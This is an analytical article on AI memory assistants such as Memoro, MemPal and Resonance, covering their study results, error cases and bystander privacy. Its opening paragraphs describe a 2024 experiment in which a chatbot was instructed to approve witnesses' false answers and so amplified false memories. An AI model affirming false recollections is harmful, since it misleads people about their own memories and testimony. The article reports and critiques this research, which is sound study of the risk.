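News coverage of the 2024 experiment has tended to report the striking result but omit the instructions given to the chatbot. The Atlantic presented the experiment in August 2024 as part of a growing body of research on how chatbots mislead people. Its quotation from Loftus, about what happens when you give people feedback on their answers, identified the likely mechanism but didn't convey that the researchers had told the chatbot to approve false answers.

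Flam (2025), in the Bloomberg column *AI Doesn’t Just Lie — It Can Make You Believe It*, described the experiment less accurately. In the Deccan Herald's reprint, Flam writes that chatbot interrogators altered testimony "simply by embedding suggestions into their questions". This describes the pre-scripted chatbot, but the headline result came from the generative one.

The Washington Post returned to the subject on 15 October 2026 with an article in which Maes described the experiment on altered photographs. IT之家's account of the article covers the witness interviews in one sentence, which gives the threefold increase over the control group but omits the instructions and the smaller gap between the chatbot and the form. Shorter retellings concentrated on the photographs. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, described that experiment accurately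 enough. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, blamed the effect on "reliance on AI", although the participants hadn't relied on AI for anything and had been shown altered pictures by researchers.

The MIT Media Lab page on the three studies gave journalists some encouragement to overstate the finding. It describes AI as having an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory", but the witness-interview experiment had no human interviewer for comparison.

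Zhou and colleagues also rely on the finding, citing it among "established findings" that GPT-based systems can amplify false memories. They give this as a reason for comparing two versions of GPT-4 with each other rather than with a group that wrote its statements alone. But in their pilot, people's recall kept changing even in a condition without GPT-4, which makes such a group more necessary for measuring how ordinary GPT-4 affects a witness's memory.

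## Memoro, a wearable assistant that supplies forgotten details

Zulfikar's own devices are meant to give people accurate details, drawn from a record of the user's life, whereas the chatbot in the witness interviews gave false ones by design. The best documented device is Memoro, a headset that records its wearer's conversations and plays a forgotten name or fact into their ear at the press of a button.

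Zulfikar and colleagues (2024) presented Memoro at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They mainly wanted to know whether a wearable assistant could help someone during a conversation without disrupting it. Their study provides much less evidence on whether wearers remember things correctly.

### How Memoro finds a missing word

The headset's microphone picks up speech from the wearer and anyone nearby, and Google's speech recognition turns it into text. Memoro keeps the latest 75 characters, roughly 14 words, in a buffer called the current context. As new speech comes in, Memoro moves older text out of the buffer and saves it in timestamped blocks.

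Memoro makes the blocks searchable by using a small language model to convert each one into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a search for "What are his outdoor hobbies?" can find "He likes to hike and jog" even though the two have no keywords in common.

Suppose the wearer is talking to a supermarket attendant and has forgotten the last item on their list. In Query Mode, they say "I have bought eggs and bread", then hold down the button and ask, "What was the third thing?" The question is unclear on its own, so Memoro combines it with the current context, converts the result into a vector and looks for the ten closest passages. It passes these, in chronological order, to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with instructions to answer from them or reply that it doesn't know. GPT-3 then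 shortens its answer, cutting anything the wearer has just said. The wearer hears "Bananas" through a bone-conduction headset, which sends sound through the bones of the head and leaves the ears open.

Queryless Mode lets the wearer get information without asking a question. The wearer says "I have bought eggs and bread but need to buy" and presses the button. GPT-3 then writes the question it infers from the unfinished sentence, and the search runs as before. This spares the wearer an awkward aside to a machine, but if GPT-3 infers the wrong question, the answer will be wrong even if the search works perfectly.

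### Conversations about invented people

Twenty people aged 18 to 32 tested the system. They heard two-minute introductions to four fictional people, with so much detail that remembering it all would be very difficult. William, for instance, is a software engineer in Austin with two children, two successful apps and two favourite authors. After each introduction, participants did some maths as a distraction and then talked about the person with a researcher, who worked in six scripted questions. For example, the researcher mentioned that William's birthday was coming up and asked which authors he likes.

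Each participant had one conversation without a device and one with each of three systems. Two of the systems were Memoro's modes, and the third was a baseline that used the same search but ignored the current context, so participants had to ask it complete questions. The baseline replied in full sentences.

| Condition | Confidence in recall (out of 100) | Naturalness (1 to 7) | Incorrect answers | "Don't know" answers |
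|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 43.1 | 5.75 | – | – |
| Baseline | 75.4 | 4.30 | 2.9% | 11.7% |
| Query Mode | 80.0 | 4.25 | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Queryless Mode | 77.1 | 4.55 | 23.5% | 0.7% |

The first two columns show how participants rated themselves, and the last two describe the systems' answers. Most of the remaining answers were correct (84.0% in Query Mode and 70.7% in Queryless Mode), and a few failed because the software misheard someone.

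Memoro did become less of a nuisance. Query Mode's answers averaged 16.6 characters, 85% fewer than the baseline's 115.4, and participants found their length much more appropriate. Zulfikar and colleagues' conclusion that Memoro preserved the quality of conversation is a little generous. They base it on participants' ratings of their attention, concentration, eye contact and ease, which didn't differ significantly between conditions. But participants felt they acted less naturally with every device than without one, and the results for concentration (P = 0.066) and eye contact (P = 0.072) were close enough to significance that a study of 20 people can't rule out a real decline in either.

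The rise in confidence is large, but the long-winded baseline produced most of it too, so it seems to come from having an assistant at all. Participants may also have been rating themselves and the device together, because the questionnaire asked about "my ability to recall the information" after a conversation in which the device had been supplying that information.

Nobody scored the participants' own answers against the scripts. Zulfikar and colleagues defend the self-ratings by noting that people who trust their memory more tend to perform better on memory tests. But that doesn't show that a device that raises confidence raises accuracy by a similar amount. Participants' answers probably improved, since the task was hard and Memoro was usually right, but the study didn't measure by how much.

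### "Neil Gaiman and Ursula"

Two researchers checked the answers for accuracy without knowing which system had produced each one. About 10 of the 150 answers in Query Mode were wrong, compared with about 33 of the 140 in Queryless Mode. Participants' confidence was only slightly lower in Queryless Mode, at 77.1 compared with 80.0. Some participants noticed mistakes and asked again, so fewer errors may have reached the conversation than these counts suggest. The researchers don't report how many did.

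Half the participants still liked Queryless Mode best. They said it took the least effort and interrupted the conversation least, and one found it "a bit difficult and rude" to question a device while talking to someone. That preference is reasonable when the subject is a fictional engineer's taste in books, but less so when someone is trying to recall the dose of a medicine.

One participant in Queryless Mode was trying to name William's favourite authors, got as far as "Neil Gaiman and Ursula" and pressed the button to get the rest of the name, "K. Le Guin". The whole sentence fitted into the 75-character buffer, so GPT-3 had the context it needed. But it inferred the question "What are William Thompson's hobbies and interests?", which is so broad that even a search that worked perfectly could have brought back hiking or fishing.

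An error like this is easy to catch because "Hiking" is not a plausible surname for Ursula. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice. In another exchange, a participant was describing the house of Emily, an architect whose introduction mentions black stained-glass windows. GPT-3 inferred a question that referred to "blue stained glass windows", and the answer included "blue windows". The speech recognition may have misheard "black", or GPT-3 may have made up the colour. Either way, the software generated a misleading question and answered it, and the participant heard only the answer.

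Memoro also does nothing to correct the wearer. One participant said that a man liked hiking and mountain biking, then pressed the button for more. GPT-3 inferred a question about William and answered "Camping, fishing". William does like camping and fishing, but the mountain biker in the scripts is Benjamin. Either the participant was talking about William and had confused the two men, in which case Memoro helped to finish a mistaken sentence, or the participant was talking about Benjamin and Memoro supplied details about the wrong man. The instructions tell GPT-3 to leave out what the wearer has already said, and no step compares the wearer's words with the recording.

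Query Mode gave about nine "don't know" answers and Queryless Mode gave one, which is another reason to prefer Query Mode when accuracy matters. The difference is probably because people sometimes ask about things the recording doesn't contain, whereas GPT-3 tends to infer questions that the recording can answer. Queryless Mode therefore rarely indicates that it has nothing useful to offer.

### Could a wrong answer become a false memory?

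Zulfikar and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM can invent answers that aren't in the stored record, and that contradictory records can lead to wrong suggestions. They also warn that retrieval could contribute to "unintended altering and manipulation of captured memories", based on research showing that recalling some memories strengthens them and weakens related ones that people don't recall. If Memoro kept supplying Le Guin's name, for example, its wearer might find it harder to think of Gaiman's, which would be forgetting rather than a false memory.

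Nobody tested what participants remembered later, so the idea that Memoro's mistakes can produce false memories is an inference from other research. The wearer presses the button to fill a gap in their memory and gets an answer without a source, which are the conditions for a source monitoring error. The wearer often repeats the answer aloud as part of their own sentence, and has good reason to trust it because it supposedly comes from a recording of their own life. However, unlike the chatbot in the witness interviews, Memoro doesn't praise its wearer or elaborate on a false detail. Researchers could test the effect directly by planting a few wrong answers, bringing participants back a week later without the headset, and asking what they remembered and how they knew it.

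Another team, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), has designed an assistant with this risk in mind. In *REMORA*, they argue that a fluent but invented answer about someone's own past is "a corrupted memory", because the person has no other copy to check it against. That claim is too strong when the wearer rejects or forgets the answer, but their remedy is sensible. The assistant shows which conversation each answer came from and when it took place, and it declines to answer when it finds no evidence.

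Jawaid and colleagues credit none of the earlier systems in their comparison, including Memoro, with giving evidence for its answers or admitting when it doesn't know. They are wrong about the second feature, since Memoro's instructions require it, but right that Memoro doesn't give its evidence. Memoro already stores the time and text of each passage, so a second press of the button could play the passage behind an answer. That would take longer than hearing "Bananas", but the wearer would only need it when in doubt.

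### Ten days with Memoro V2

Memoro's first users were young, though it probably suits older people better. For a second version, the researchers surveyed 100 older adults about their needs, then added daily summaries of conversations and reminders based on commitments the wearer makes aloud. Ten people aged 60 to 86 wore Memoro V2 in their everyday lives for ten days. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Memoro*, they recorded over 140 hours of speech and interacted with their stored memories more than 460 times. That is about 1.4 hours of speech and between four and five interactions per person per day.

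They planned in the morning, asked for help during the day and reviewed their conversations at night. Some prepared for sensitive conversations or reflected on how they communicated. No full paper on the study seems to have appeared, and the page gives no error rates. Error rates matter more for V2 than for the original, because a daily summary covers things the wearer may remember well. One wrong detail might change what the wearer reports, as in Sim, Eiger and Kohno's traffic-accident experiment, although nobody has tested this with V2.

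### MemPal and Resonance

*MemPal* (Maniar, Chan and colleagues, 2025), on which Zulfikar is third of six authors, describes a device that helps older people find things they have mislaid at home. A camera worn at the neck films what the wearer handles, and AI writes a text diary that the wearer can question aloud ("Pal, where are my keys?"). Fifteen people aged 62 to 96 each hid or put down 20 objects at home and searched for them 40 minutes later. They found 97% with MemPal's spoken help and 81% without help, but the first figure leaves out every case in which MemPal gave a wrong answer, and only 72% of its answers were right. With all the data included, the difference just missed significance (P = 0.054). In the team's earlier interviews, carers and doctors described people with memory problems who unknowingly misreported what they had done. Maniar and colleagues suggest that an activity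 log could give doctors a more objective record. This use is promising, but the log would need to be more reliable.

Resonance is an AI journal, and Zulfikar is first author of its study. The user records something that happened that day, GPT-4 suggests a pleasant activity based on the five most similar past entries, and the user spends 30 seconds imagining it. For example, someone who had written about a camping trip and a grandfather's telescope might be offered a stargazing picnic. *Resonance* (Zulfikar, Chiaravalloti and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI journal with an ordinary one among 55 people over two weeks. Average depression scores fell from 6.11 to 4.96 on a 24-point scale in the group using Resonance and stayed level in the other group. However, positive mood rose significantly during daily sessions only in the group without AI.

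The Resonance study also contains the clearest link between Zulfikar's inventions and research on false memory. Zulfikar and colleagues cite Loftus and warn that such a system "could unintentionally distort logged memories", though they didn't test for this. It could plausibly happen because users describe imagined activities in the same detail as real events, and the journal displays the two side by side. Months later, someone might remember a picnic and be unsure whether it took place.

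### Recording other people

A memory assistant that records conversations also records people who never chose to use it. Zulfikar and colleagues assume everyone has consented and acknowledge the prototype doesn't deal with this problem. In some places, recording people without their knowledge is illegal. Memoro stores its transcripts locally, but it relies on Google to transcribe speech and OpenAI to answer questions, so bystanders' words would pass through both companies' systems.

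Because the headset is discreet, consent is harder to obtain. In Queryless Mode, the other person may not realise that the wearer is consulting a device. One participant preferred Query Mode because asking aloud let the other person know. For V2, MIT Media Lab reports that ten older adults came to see continuous recording as "integral" instead of "intrusive". But they had agreed to wear the device and were benefiting from it. Their friends, relatives and doctors might feel differently about being recorded.

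Privacy worries can also make these tools less useful. Some Resonance users held back personal details, which left the AI with less information to use. Jawaid and colleagues concluded from their survey and pilot study that privacy was a bigger obstacle to adoption than accuracy.

Zulfikar and colleagues suggest letting people opt in or out, erasing material on request, recognising speakers by voice to manage permissions, and storing AI-written notes instead of transcripts. Notes would keep bystanders' exact words off file, but they would also remove the best way to catch the AI's mistakes. MemPal already keeps only a text diary and no images. MIT Media Lab's *MemPal* presents this as preserving privacy, but if the diary records the wrong room for the keys, there is no picture to check. A compromise would be to keep the original for a few days so that doubtful answers can be checked, and then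 delete it, though someone who never agreed to be recorded might object even to that.
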